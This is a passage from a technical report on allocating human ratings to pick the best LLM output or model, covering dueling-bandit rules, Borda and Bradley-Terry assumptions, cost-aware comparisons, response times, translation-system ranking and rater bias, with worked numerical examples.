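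*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* finds a Condorcet winner in each of four Chatbot Arena datasets, but in two of them some models below the winner form cycles. On vision tasks, people preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Gemini 2.0 Flash. A cycle among image generators has win rates of only 51% and 52%, so noise might explain it.

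### The Bradley-Terry model

The most common way to rule out cycles is to assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each arm a strength s and sets

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Two outputs of equal strength each win 50% of the time, while a lead of 1 gives the stronger output a 73% win rate and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The model assumes that all outputs lie on one quality scale and that only the distance between them matters. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, X must beat Z 69% of the time. Under the model, cycles are impossible, and the Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winners are the same arm. Real preferences can break these assumptions when answers differ in several ways, for example if one is more accurate, another shorter and a third better written.

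In return, only K − 1 numbers need to be estimated, since adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing. For a hundred outputs, that is 99 numbers instead of 4,950. A duel also provides evidence about arms that were not in it. If W has beaten X and Y has beaten Z, a win for X over Y suggests that W is better than Z.

Parametric models of the comparisons may help less than they seem to when there is plenty of data. In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016), the gain from such models is a logarithmic factor, which may not justify the loss of robustness when the model fits badly. The paper's rule estimates one average win rate per item instead of a separate win rate for every pair.

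The running example gives approval rates rather than win rates, so using it for duels requires an extra assumption. If each answer's strength is the log-odds of its approval rate, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), then A beats B in 54.6% of duels, C in 60.9%, D in 70% and E in 77.8%. After about 320 duels between A and B, the chance that B wins the majority falls to 5%. Scoring took 1,470 ratings to reach the same reliability. Even if a duel takes twice as long as a rating because the rater reads two answers, duels need less than half the work.

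How much duels reduce the number of ratings depends on whether people who approve of both answers can still tell which is better. If they chose at random whenever they approved of both or of neither, A would win only 52% of duels. It would then take about 1,690 duels to get the chance of picking the wrong answer down to 5%, and scoring would take fewer ratings.

### Comparing each answer with a random opponent

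The *Borda reduction* applies the rules for ordinary best-arm identification to comparisons without the Bradley-Terry model. Whenever the rule calls for a rating of an answer, a rater compares that answer with another one picked at random, and the rating records whether it wins. This gives a yes-or-no rating whose true quality, θ, is the answer's chance of winning, called its Borda score. Successive elimination, LUCB, Track-and-Stop and sequential halving then all work unchanged. For A to E, the Borda scores are 0.66, 0.61, 0.53, 0.41 and 0.30.

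Jamieson and colleagues proved that, if nothing is known about the pattern of win rates, the reduction is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors. When there are at least four arms, all win rates are between 3/8 and 5/8, and δ is at most 0.15, any rule needs on average at least (1/90)·ln(1/(2δ)) times the sum of 1/Δ² duels, where the gaps Δ are now differences in Borda score.

But separating two close candidates takes more duels against random opponents than against each other. In the running example, A and B need about 460 duels each against random opponents, or 910 in total, compared with 320 direct duels. The difference grows as more weak outputs join the pool. Suppose that A beats B 55% of the time, and that both beat each of 98 other outputs 75% of the time. About 270 direct duels are enough to separate A and B with 5% error. With random opponents, each would need about a million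 duels, because their Borda scores differ by only 0.001.

Relying on direct duels is safe only if the winner also has the higher Borda score. This is always true under Bradley-Terry, but not in the table above, where P beats Q but Q has the higher Borda score. The lower bound is consistent with this because it applies to rules that must allow for any pattern of win rates.

Jamieson and colleagues propose a compromise that compares two candidates on the few opponents against which their results differ most. If those few opponents account for nearly all the difference, the number of duels grows roughly like K·ln K instead of K². On two sets of web-search data, their rule needed as few as half the duels of the Borda reduction. *Duel-Evolve* (2026), which has a language model compare its own candidate outputs, follows the similar principle that a comparison is most informative when either candidate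 could plausibly be the best.

### Which rules suit human raters?

Most dueling-bandit rules come from research on automatic systems, where comparisons are easy to repeat. With people, each repetition requires a new rater. Yan and colleagues therefore looked for rules that handle near-ties, avoid repeating the same pair too often, and need a number of comparisons that grows little faster than the number of items.

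Four rules were simulated on 100 items, with a limit of 1,000 comparisons. In one test, the items had a strict order, and the better item in any pair won with probability 0.75. In the other, two items tied for best and the remaining 98 were all equal. Each of the top two beat each of the 98 with probability 0.75.

| Rule | Runs that found the best item (strict order) | Runs that found at least one of the two best (many ties) | Comparisons used | Raters needed for the most repeated pair |
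|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | 124 | 717 | 1,000 | 4–24 |
| MergeDTS | 108 | 639 | 1,000 | 28–93 |
| Round-efficient dueling bandits | 141 | 769 | 1,000 | 2–5 |
| Clarke and colleagues' rule | 502 | 760 | 592–764 | 2–5 |
| The same with an extra final round | 510 | 814 | 616–795 | 3–6 |

(Each test had 1,000 runs. Ranges cover both tests.)

Clarke and colleagues designed their rule for judging search results, and it has no theoretical guarantee. It pairs each item with at least seven random others and drops the items that win fewer than half of their comparisons. It repeats this until nine or fewer items are left, then has raters compare every remaining pair. In effect, it combines the Borda reduction with something like sequential halving.

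Its lead is smaller than it looks in the table, because it often returns several items tied for first place. In the strict-order test, it returned the best item 502 times and other items 995 times, so about a third of the items it returned were correct. The next highest share was 12%, for double Thompson sampling. In *Offline Evaluation via Human Preference Judgments*, a thesis that extends the paper, Yan found two promising rules rather than one but also went on to use this one.

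Yan and colleagues then used it to find the best passages for 50 search questions, with 10,697 usable judgements from crowd workers at just under 36 cents each. The software placed the passages on the left or right at random, so that raters' preference for one side would not favour either. When new raters repeated the final round, the two rounds shared a top passage for only 22 of the 50 questions. One comparison per pair of finalists is evidently not enough when the finalists are close.

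### Scores first, comparisons later

Comparisons waste raters' effort at the start, when many pairs consist of two poor answers. Scores can identify the poor answers with little effort but are less effective at ordering the good ones. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, built a rule that chooses between scoring and comparing after every rating.

The model gives each item a hidden quality that determines both its chance of a thumbs-up and its chance of winning a comparison. For most of the budget, the rule for choosing ratings picks the score or comparison that most reduces, per unit of cost, the expected loss from items on the wrong side of the selection cut-off. Near the end, it chooses ratings only for their immediate effect on the final selection. Doing this from the start works badly because one yes or no often can't change the current selection,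 which leaves the rule with no basis for choosing between ratings.

Goldberger and Rudi simulated pools of 10 to 160 items, with a budget of four scores per item. Scores were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, but each comparison used two or three times as much of the budget as a score. They measured how far the selected items fell short of the true best in quality, which is the simple regret when only one item is selected.

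In the detailed example, the rule spent the first half of the budget mostly on scores, spreading them almost evenly at first and then concentrating on the better items. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparing items near the cut-off. Using only scores gave a loss 1.34 to 15.9 times as large as the mixed rule's. Whether scores helped depended on how much of the budget a comparison used. When a comparison used twice as much as a score, using only comparisons was about as good as mixing the two. Raising that to three times as much increased the loss by 57–167% with comparisons alone, but only by 43–88% with the mixed rule.

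A much simpler plan, which used scores for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the second, did worse than the full rule in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%. It did slightly better in the other two, but those differences were within the noise. The plan still used the paper's method to decide which items to rate, so the result shows only that the timing of the switch from scores to comparisons can be fairly crude.

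All of these results come from simulated raters who follow the model. The rule still performed well when half the raters were strict and half lenient. When raters were much more accurate than assumed, its loss rose by 41% with 80 items and 74% with 160, because it assigned high confidence to a few good items too early and sampled the others too little. None of the tests included a shared rater bias towards particular items.

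### When some comparisons cost more than others

If the arms are language models, some cost far more per answer than others. In *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) define the cost of a comparison as the sum of the two models' prices and look for the Condorcet winner at the lowest total cost. To rule out a model, it is enough to show that some other model beats it, even if that other model isn't the best.

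The paper's lower bound uses the cheapest way to rule out each inferior model m. Let c be a model's price and d the Kullback–Leibler divergence for yes-or-no ratings. Let αₘ = max d(pₘₙ, ½)/(cₘ + cₙ) be the most evidence per unit of cost from comparing m with any opponent n that beats it. The expected total cost is at least ln(1/(4δ)) times the sum of 1/αₘ over the inferior models. The paper also gives a version of Track-and-Stop that achieves this bound as δ goes to zero.

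The full version of *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* has an example with three models. Model 1 beats model 2 in 63% of duels and model 3 in 65%, and model 2 beats model 3 in 60%. Model 1 costs 4 per answer and the others cost 1. A duel between models 1 and 3 gives 0.046 units of evidence against model 3 and costs 5. A duel between models 2 and 3 gives only 0.020 units but costs 2, so it gives slightly more evidence per unit of cost. The best plan therefore uses 63% of the duels to compare models 2 and 3, although neither is the best model, and the rest to compare models 1 and 2.

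On the four Chatbot Arena datasets, taking prices into account reduced the total cost by only 2.4–5.9% compared with ignoring them. Replacing the stopping test with one based on confidence intervals saved another 4–48%. These costs leave out the rater's pay. If pay is the main expense, all comparisons cost about the same, and choosing cheap ones saves even less.

### What response times add

A choice shows which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. Psychologists have found that people decide faster when their preference is strong, so timing the choice gives more information without extra work from the rater. The usual explanation is the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold a for one option or −a for the other. The average rate of build-up, u, is the difference in how much the rater values the two options.

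Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use this model's formulas for choice probability and average decision time. The probability of choosing the first option is 1/(1 + exp(−2au)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a difference in strength of 2au. The average decision time is (a/u)·tanh(au), which approaches its maximum, a², as u goes to zero. If c is +1 when the rater chooses the first option and −1 otherwise, the average of c divided by the average decision time is u/a, which gives the strength of the preference up to a scale factor.

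Decision times are most useful for easy pairs. If nearly everyone chooses the same answer, more choices reveal little about whether the preference is strong or overwhelming, but the decision times still differ. For close pairs, decision times barely differ. With the win rates assumed above for the running example, the model predicts that raters would decide between A and B only 0.3% faster than between two equally good answers, compared with 11% faster for A and E and 57% faster for a pair with a 99% win rate. A difference of 0.3% is far too small to detect among the normal variation in decision times. Li and colleagues likewise found that an estimate from choices alone might be better when most pairs are hard.

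Even so, adding response times to the same rule consistently reduced its errors in their simulations of fixed-budget best-arm identification, which were based on three datasets of people choosing between foods. The budget was a number of seconds. Their method assumes that each option's value depends on known features, so easy comparisons also help to estimate the values of the close candidates. Without shared features, response times from comparing A with E would do little to show whether A is better than B.

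Response times can help more when training reward models, which must learn about many outputs of unequal quality. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to neural-network reward models, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) allows raters to have different preferences, and therefore different values of u for the same pair.

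Response times are harder to interpret for AI answers than for snacks. Li and colleagues assume that each person needs a fixed amount of time to take in the options before starting to decide, but reading two long answers takes much longer than reading two short ones. They also warn that the times are reliable only if people stay focused, which is hard to ensure with crowd workers.

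## How much human rating does adaptive allocation save in practice?

In the running example, sequential halving needs about 2,130 ratings to do what equal allocation does with 3,675, a saving of 42%. Experiments on real data have produced savings from under 1% to 72%, partly because they cover different tasks. Almost all of them are simulations that look up stored judgements instead of asking people for new ones.

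### Three tasks that look alike

In the running example, the task is to pick the best answer to one prompt. Each arm is an answer, and ratings of the same answer vary only because raters differ.

When the arms are models, each rating judges one model's answer to one prompt, and true quality is an average over both prompts and people. The choice of prompts also adds noise, because a mediocre model may happen to get prompts that suit it. The buyer must also decide whether to use the next rating for a new prompt or for another opinion on an old one.

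Choosing comparisons to train a reward model isn't a best-arm problem, because there is no single winner to find, but close pairs again need the most ratings. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies many prompts with two responses each. The goal is a reward model that, with probability at least 1 − δ, prefers the right response in every pair.

Ranking all five answers in the running example requires separating C from B and D from E, as well as A from B. If we measure each answer's difficulty by 1/Δ², where Δ is now the distance to its nearest neighbour, C, D and E account for 28% of the total, compared with 10% when the task is only to find the best answer.

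Zhao and Jun's practical rule keeps a confidence interval for the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair. If the interval excludes zero, the preferred response is clear, even if the interval is wide. Among the remaining pairs, the rule selects the one whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero, and that pair is labeled next. For example, a pair with an estimated difference of 0.8 ± 0.5 needs no more labels, but a pair at 0.1 ± 0.2 does because its interval includes zero.

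They compare this with always asking about the pair with the widest interval. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, and the reward difference is ε in one pair and 1 in the others. Ignoring logarithms, their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels, and the widest-interval rule needs d/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the two expressions equal 200 and 10,000.

The test of the rule used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between AI responses and counted the recorded human choice as correct. With the same number of labels, the rule consistently produced a more accurate reward model than five other selection rules did. The evidence that this leads to better outputs is weaker. Each reward model picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models scored the picks. Some of the confidence intervals for the improvement included zero.

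Zhao and Jun also have a version with a proven guarantee, but it requires a second label for every comparison it selected, because the confidence bound for the final reward model is valid only if the choice of comparisons didn't depend on the labels used to fit the model.

### Ranking translation systems

Machine translation has unusually good data for testing best-arm rules. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which people score many systems on the same texts. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) treat each system as an arm and one human score for one translated text as a rating. They simulated different sampling rules on 37 campaigns from 2023 to 2025, each covering one language pair in one year. The campaigns averaged 15 systems and 570 texts, and together they contain about 290,000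 scores.

All systems go through the texts in the same order. When a rule selects a system for another rating, that system gets the score for the next text. If one system has 80 ratings and another has 50, they have 50 texts in common, and the difficulty of those texts largely cancels out when we compare the two. Zouhar and colleagues prove that, under a simple additive model of scores, this overlap makes the estimated difference between two systems as precise as possible. They also prove that a score on a new text is worth more than a second score on an old one.

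Each rule starts with five texts per system and then chooses as follows:

| Rule | Which system gets the next rating | Agreement weighted towards the top | Unweighted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All systems equally | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| Rank sampling | A random one, with chance proportional to 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.885 |
| Confusion minimization | The one whose next rating should add most to certainty about the order | 0.950 | 0.881 |
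| Successive rejects | All survivors equally, dropping the worst after each phase | 0.949 | 0.878 |
| ε-greedy | The current leader about half the time, otherwise another | 0.947 | 0.873 |
| Boltzmann sampling | A random one, with chance rising with its average score | 0.943 | 0.891 |
| Upper confidence bound | The one with the highest upper bound | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Sequential halving | All survivors equally, dropping the worse half after each round | 0.937 | 0.834 |
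| Greedy oracle | The one that a look at the complete scores shows to be most useful | 0.951 | 0.894 |

The agreement measure is Kendall's τ. A pair of systems counts +1 if the estimated order matches the true ranking and −1 if it doesn't, and τ is the average over all pairs. The weighted version multiplies 1/rank² for one system by 1/rank² for the other to get each pair's weight. With 15 systems, pairs that include the top system account for 82% of the weight. The results are averages over different budget sizes.

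Raising the weighted agreement from 0.924 to 0.951 reduces the weighted share of misordered pairs from 3.8% to about 2.5%, with the same number of ratings. Zouhar and colleagues don't convert this into a number of ratings saved. Rank sampling also does as well as the greedy oracle, which no real evaluation could use, so a better way of choosing systems may add little. However, the overall ranking gets slightly worse, as the unweighted agreement falls from 0.892 to 0.885.

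They also prove that rank sampling is optimal under certain assumptions. If system m has nₘ ratings with variance σ² each, its average has variance σ²/nₘ. Let ωₘ be the importance of placing system m correctly. For a fixed total number of ratings, the sum of ωₘσ²/nₘ is smallest when nₘ is proportional to √ωₘ. So if ωₘ is 1/rank², the best nₘ is proportional to 1/rank.

The proof assumes that the errors in the averages are normal, independent and equally noisy for every system. In the WMT data, better systems had slightly less noisy scores, and the errors are correlated because the systems share texts. The proof also minimizes a weighted sum of variances because the chance of a wrong ranking was too hard to minimize directly. The proof therefore doesn't use the gaps between systems, and rank sampling keeps rating the leader even when it is far ahead. Zouhar and colleagues designed confusion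 minimization to avoid this, but it did no better than rank sampling on the WMT data.

If the ranks were known, rank sampling would give A 44% of the ratings, B 22%, C 15%, D 11% and E 9%. On a budget of 1,500, it would misorder A and B about 10% of the time, compared with 15% for equal allocation and 8% for sequential halving. On the WMT data, rank sampling beat sequential halving, probably because the agreement measure also depends on getting second and third place right. Rank sampling also doesn't require the buyer to fix the budget beforehand.

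The "true ranking" in these simulations is the order of the systems' average scores across all human scores in the campaign. A rule that uses all the scores therefore agrees with it perfectly, even if noise has put two close systems in the wrong order. The "true ranking" also includes any bias the raters share.

The order of the texts matters too. When the easiest texts came first, rank sampling's weighted agreement dropped to 0.849, below uniform sampling's 0.873, because the systems with few ratings had been tested only on easy texts. Estimating each text's difficulty and filling in the missing scores raised rank sampling's agreement to 0.903. With that correction and texts ordered by difficulty per minute of annotation time, rank sampling reached 0.962 and uniform sampling 0.942. According to Zouhar and colleagues, the 2026 WMT competition has already used dynamic sampling with live raters.

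### Choosing which prompts to label

In *Which LLM to pick?*, Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of reference answers needed by selecting prompts rather than dropping models. Prompts arrive one at a time, and every candidate model answers each of them. Their method, Online LLM Picker, determines whether to request a reference answer for the prompt. One reference answer is enough to score all the candidates, so dropping a weak model would not reduce the number needed.

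A reference answer is most useful when it separates the models that could still be the best. To estimate this before paying for one, the method treats each model's answer in turn as the reference and computes how much the models' scores would vary, giving more weight to models that have done well so far. It then multiplies the largest variance by a measure of how uncertain it still is which model is best. The result is the probability of buying the reference answer, subject to a minimum that falls over time.

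Turrin and colleagues ran 500 random streams of prompts on each of ten datasets. They counted how many reference answers each method needed before it picked the best model in every stream. These are six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Models | Prompts | Labelled by Online LLM Picker | Labelled by the best alternative | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a text) | 5 | 5,000 | 17% | 60% | 72% |
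| Arithmetic problems | 13 | 700 | 28% | 91% | 69% |
| FinQA (financial questions) | 22 | 500 | 47% | 72% | 35% |
| MT-Bench (conversations) | 6 | 78 | 72% | 92% | 22% |
| LongForm-QA, canonical version | 54 | 600 | 84% | 97% | 13% |
| Grammar correction | 5 | 2,000 | 74% | 74.5% | 0.7% |

The saving was below 23% on five of the ten datasets, and on those five the method still needed labels for between 72% and 84% of the prompts. It was less useful to a buyer who would accept any model within 2.5% of the best score. For that buyer, it saved labels on five datasets, made no difference on three, and needed 20% and 28% more labels than the best alternative on the other two.

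A program, not people, scored the models' answers in this experiment by comparing them with the reference answers, using either shared wording or similarity of meaning. The correct choice was the model with the best total score over the whole stream. The savings may not carry over to human ratings, because a rater has to read each model's answer separately. On the dataset with 54 models, one labelled prompt would need 54 ratings, and dropping weak models would reduce that number.

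Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, reduce the need for expert labels by using cheap AI predictions where these are reliable. They estimate the average outcome of a policy rather than find a best arm. In their main application, they study how more frequent outreach would affect housing, using about 40,000 case notes from a nonprofit that helps homeless people.

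Experts label records in two batches. The first is a random sample, which shows where the predictions are unreliable. In the second, a record's chance of being labelled is proportional to the standard deviation of what the prediction leaves uncertain, with more weight on records that matter more to the policy. The final estimate uses the expert labels to correct the predictions. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the experts are right.

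This design matched the precision of random labelling with 26–31% fewer expert labels for housing placement and 25–28% fewer for progress towards a housing application. Chae and colleagues repeated the test on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), using the votes as expert labels. For a policy that gives the models equal exposure, the design needed 37–48% fewer labels than random labelling to produce a confidence interval of the same width, at budgets of 30–50% of all labels. They also report that its root-mean-square error was 55–62% lower at every budget.

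These savings are for estimating an average, which Chae and colleagues note is a different problem from identifying the best arm. Their design assigns labels where the predictions are poor, while a best-arm rule assigns them to the closest contenders.

### How close are real models?

The number of comparisons a team needs depends mostly on how often people prefer one model to the other. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured this for 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 non-tied votes. The *preference margin*, m, is the distance of the win rate from 50%. Lee writes it as δ, but this report already uses δ for the risk of error.

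Half of the pairs had a margin of 0.32 or more, so people preferred the better model at least 82% of the time. Such a pair needs about 26 votes. But six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, or a win rate of 57%, and a pair that close needs about 506 votes. Near-ties were about as common for image generators, at 14.2% of comparisons, and much more common for code generators, at 41%.

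The vote counts come from the formula n ≈ 2.63/m², which gives a test at the 5% significance level a 90% chance of detecting the difference. This is a stricter requirement than picking the right winner. About 0.68/m² votes, or 130 for a margin of 0.072, are enough to reduce the chance that the worse model wins the majority to 5%. For A and B in the running example, Lee's test would take about 1,240 duels instead of 320.

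Well-sampled pairs may not be typical of the comparisons teams care about. Lee notes that pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes on Arena, which would make large margins look more common than they are. A team choosing between two versions of its own model will probably see a smaller margin than the median among these pairs.

Lee also argues that curated benchmarks such as MT-Bench lead to larger margins because preferences vary less from prompt to prompt, but the paper's own figures don't clearly support this. The median margin is lower on MT-Bench than on Arena (0.285 versus 0.321), and so is the tenth percentile (0.047 versus 0.082). The two samples contain different pairs of models, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

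For a single pair of models, choosing prompts carefully can reduce the number of votes if the difference between the models is concentrated in a few types of prompt. A small first round can find those types, and the remaining votes can go to them. But Lee proves that if the difference might be spread over all types, no allocation beats sampling the types in their natural proportions by more than a constant factor. In most of the Arena and MT-Bench comparisons, the difference looked spread out.

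This is consistent with the savings in the other experiments. Zouhar and colleagues save ratings by moving them from weak systems to strong ones, which isn't possible with only two systems. Turrin and colleagues look at the models' answers before deciding what to label, and Chae and colleagues use predictions of the labels. Lee's theorem doesn't cover either kind of extra information.

### More prompts or more raters per prompt?

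A team comparing models also has to decide how many people should rate each answer. Suppose it has B ratings and collects K of them for each prompt, so that it can cover B/K prompts. Let σₚ² be the variance of a model's quality across prompts and σᵣ² the variance between raters of the same answer. If all ratings come from different people, the model's average score has variance

(K·σₚ² + σᵣ²)/B.

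For a fixed total number of ratings, the variance is smallest when each prompt gets one rating (K = 1). If the variance between prompts equals the variance between ratings of the same prompt, collecting ten ratings per prompt gives 5.5 times the variance of collecting one, so it takes 5.5 times as many ratings to reach the same precision. Extra raters per prompt make sense once the team has run out of suitable prompts, or if new prompts are expensive to write.

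*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with real ratings. On a fixed budget, rating items once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many items twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items.

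The disagreement is largely about what the ratings are for. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes research by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology in which people and two AI models judge the same texts, for example by deciding whether a comment is toxic. The better model is the one whose judgements are closer to people's. The researchers built a simulator from five real datasets and tested thousands of ways to split a budget.

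Using many items with a few raters each worked best for matching the majority vote. Matching the whole spread of opinion reliably generally took more than ten raters per item, because three or four votes can't show whether people are split 60–40 or 90–10. About 1,000 ratings in total were often enough, provided the balance between items and raters per item suited the aim. The advice to use ten raters therefore applies to measuring disagreement, and a team that only wants to know which model's answers get the higher average rating is normally better off adding prompts than adding raters per prompt.

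The formula also assumes that nobody rates more than one answer. In practice the same people rate many, and a strict rater gives all of them lower scores. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these differences between raters makes results less significant, so teams need larger budgets than a simple count of ratings suggests. Its method requires records of who gave each rating, which public datasets often leave out.

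### Batches, ties and small budgets

A rule that picks each rating after seeing the previous one needs raters who answer immediately. In practice, teams send out a batch and wait, which is why Zhao and Jun selected 50 comparisons at a time in their main experiment. Elimination rules lose little from batching. With answers A to E, sequential halving uses the results only twice before the final choice. LUCB and Track-and-Stop can switch to a different answer after every rating, so with 50 ratings outstanding they may use up to 50 on an answer that the missing results would have ruled out. That loss is small in a run of 1,500 ratings but serious in a run of 100.

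Delays are a bigger problem for Online LLM Picker, which has to decide about each prompt as it arrives, using all the earlier reference answers. Zouhar and colleagues mention that raters in long campaigns may also change their standards as they see more and more strong systems.

Ties also increase the number of comparisons needed. Lee's figures include only votes with a winner, and ties are most common between models that are close. If a third of comparisons end in a tie, getting 506 usable votes takes about 760 comparisons. Treating ties as evidence instead of discarding them doesn't avoid this, since Lee found that other ways of counting them made the margins smaller and the required budgets larger.

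Many budgets are also far too small for the formal guarantees. The average WMT campaign in Zouhar and colleagues' data has about 7,800 scores for 15 systems, while Track-and-Stop would typically need 17,100 yes-or-no ratings for the five answers in the running example. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because graded scores on shared texts can be less noisy than independent yes-or-no ratings, but they show the scale of the problem. Zouhar and colleagues prove only that rank sampling eventually finds the right order as the budget grows. A team that uses it gets a better guess from the same budget, but no guaranteed limit on the chance that the guess is wrong.

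Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to find out whether a comparison is affordable. In one of the paper's examples, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, and the formula estimates that about 731 votes are needed. But the 95% confidence interval for that win rate runs from roughly 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, 66 votes would be enough, and if it is 50%, no number of votes would be enough. A pilot of this size can identify the easy comparisons, but it can't reliably estimate how many votes the close ones need.

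### What counted as the right answer

In most of these experiments, the right answer was whatever the complete set of human judgements indicated. Zouhar and colleagues used all the WMT scores, Zhao and Jun used recorded preferences, and Chae and colleagues used LMArena votes. Turrin and colleagues instead used reference answers and an automatic similarity score, which can have its own biases.

In the biased version of the running example, A is the better answer, but a complete set of ratings would score B at 0.72 and A at 0.70. An experimenter who treated this as the true ranking would count every run that chose B as a success and every run that chose A as an error. An adaptive rule could choose B with half the ratings, which would be a real saving but still the wrong choice.

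Lee's calculations show that even a little shared error matters when two models are close. With a margin of 0.05, the test needs 1,051 votes if they are independent and 1,174 if every pair has a correlation of 0.0001. At a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because the error the votes share doesn't shrink as more come in. Lee checked the Arena data for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found almost none. But prompts on Arena rarely repeat, so this check could not have detected an error common to all the votes.

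## Which rater errors do not average out, and how large are they?

Whether more ratings will correct an error depends on its source. When rater r judges output i, we can write the rating as

y = θᵢ + c − sᵣ + tᵢᵣ + q + bᵢ + e.

| Term | Meaning | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| θᵢ | True quality of the output | – |
| c | A shift that is the same for every output | Subtracting one output's average from another's |
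| sᵣ | The rater's severity | Having each rater judge every output |
| tᵢᵣ | The rater's personal taste for this output, zero on average over all raters | More raters (a panel of m leaves a variance of τ²/m) |
| q | The effect of the output's position on the screen or in the queue | Random order |
| bᵢ | Shared bias | Nothing in this table |
| e | Noise | More ratings |

In the running example, severity and taste are part of the noise because every rating comes from a new person. They need their own terms when the same people give many ratings, which is common with paid raters.

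Psychologists who study exams and questionnaires use similar equations. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, to people's scores for summaries. In this model, the log-odds of giving the next higher score equal the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, a term for the criterion, and a term for the step on the scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the same family of models for hate speech, where a severe rater has a high threshold for calling a comment hateful.

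These models can tell whether a low rating comes from a strict rater or a poor output, but they have no term for shared bias. Both θᵢ and bᵢ belong to the output and appear in every rating of it, so the models estimate θᵢ + bᵢ as its "quality".

### Errors that a good design removes

A shift shared by all outputs does little harm. If a generous wording of the question raises every approval rate by 0.05, A is still 0.04 ahead of B. Real shifts are rarely this even, because approval can't exceed 100%. If the wording instead adds 0.5 to each output's log-odds of approval, A rises to 0.79 and B to 0.76. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks to 0.032, and separating the two takes about a quarter more ratings.

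Severity cancels in the same way if each rater judges both A and B. It can bias the comparison when different people judge different outputs. If A goes to weekday raters and B to weekend raters, and the weekend raters are more lenient, their leniency raises B's scores relative to A's. Assigning raters at random turns severity into noise, and giving every rater both outputs removes it from the comparison altogether. An adaptive rule that has dropped D and E can still cancel severity among the remaining outputs, as long as each new rater judges all of them.

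Position effects can be large. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Random placement stops such an effect from favouring one output, but the effect still makes each duel less informative. With the win rates assumed earlier, A beats B in 54.6% of duels. Suppose, as an extreme case, that being on the right multiplies an output's odds of winning by four. A then wins 83% of duels on the right and 23% on the left, or 52.9% on average. The number of duels needed for a 5% chance of error rises from about 320 to about 780. Putting A on each side in exactly half the duels, instead of tossing a coin for each one, reduces this to about 500.

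### What a small panel leaves behind

Differences in taste average out only across raters. If the arms are models, a rater who likes one model's style will probably keep preferring it across prompts, so averaging a thousand of that person's ratings won't remove the preference.

Suppose a panel judges two models with true approval rates of 0.70 and 0.66. Individual raters' approval rates vary around these averages with a standard deviation of τ = 0.10, independently for the two models. With m raters and enough prompts to make the remaining noise negligible, the measured difference still has a standard deviation of √(2τ²/m). For five raters this is 0.063, which gives the panel a 26% chance of preferring the worse model. With ten raters the chance is 19%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 34 raters. Under a stopping rule that treats the panel's ratings as independent, this variation between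 raters would be left out of the calculation, and the stated confidence would eventually approach certainty.

The best recent evidence on how people differ comes from Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. Prolific sells access to research participants, and HUMAINE is its continuing study of how people judge AI models. Participants talk to two anonymous models about whatever they like and then choose a winner. By June 2026, the current run had collected 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models from 23,707 people in the UK and US.

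Prolific grouped votes by how the verdicts on separate qualities, such as task performance and trust, fitted with the overall choice. People who voted more than once repeated the same pattern 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, so people do have stable ways of judging. But a rater's past judgements didn't help predict which answer that person would choose, so the result doesn't provide a value for τ.

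Age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judge, but small differences between groups can still change a ranking when many models are nearly tied. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while the Claude Opus and GPT-chat models did better in the UK. If a team hires only British raters to choose a model for both countries, the preferences those raters have in common act as a shared bias.

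Some choices may not reflect a lasting preference. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice in 91% of these cases. This suggests that many of these preferences are weak, but because the swap came after the choice, it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, or wrong in the same direction. Where layout or instructions push weak preferences towards one kind of answer, raters share a bias because they all see the same page.

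### How drifting standards become bias

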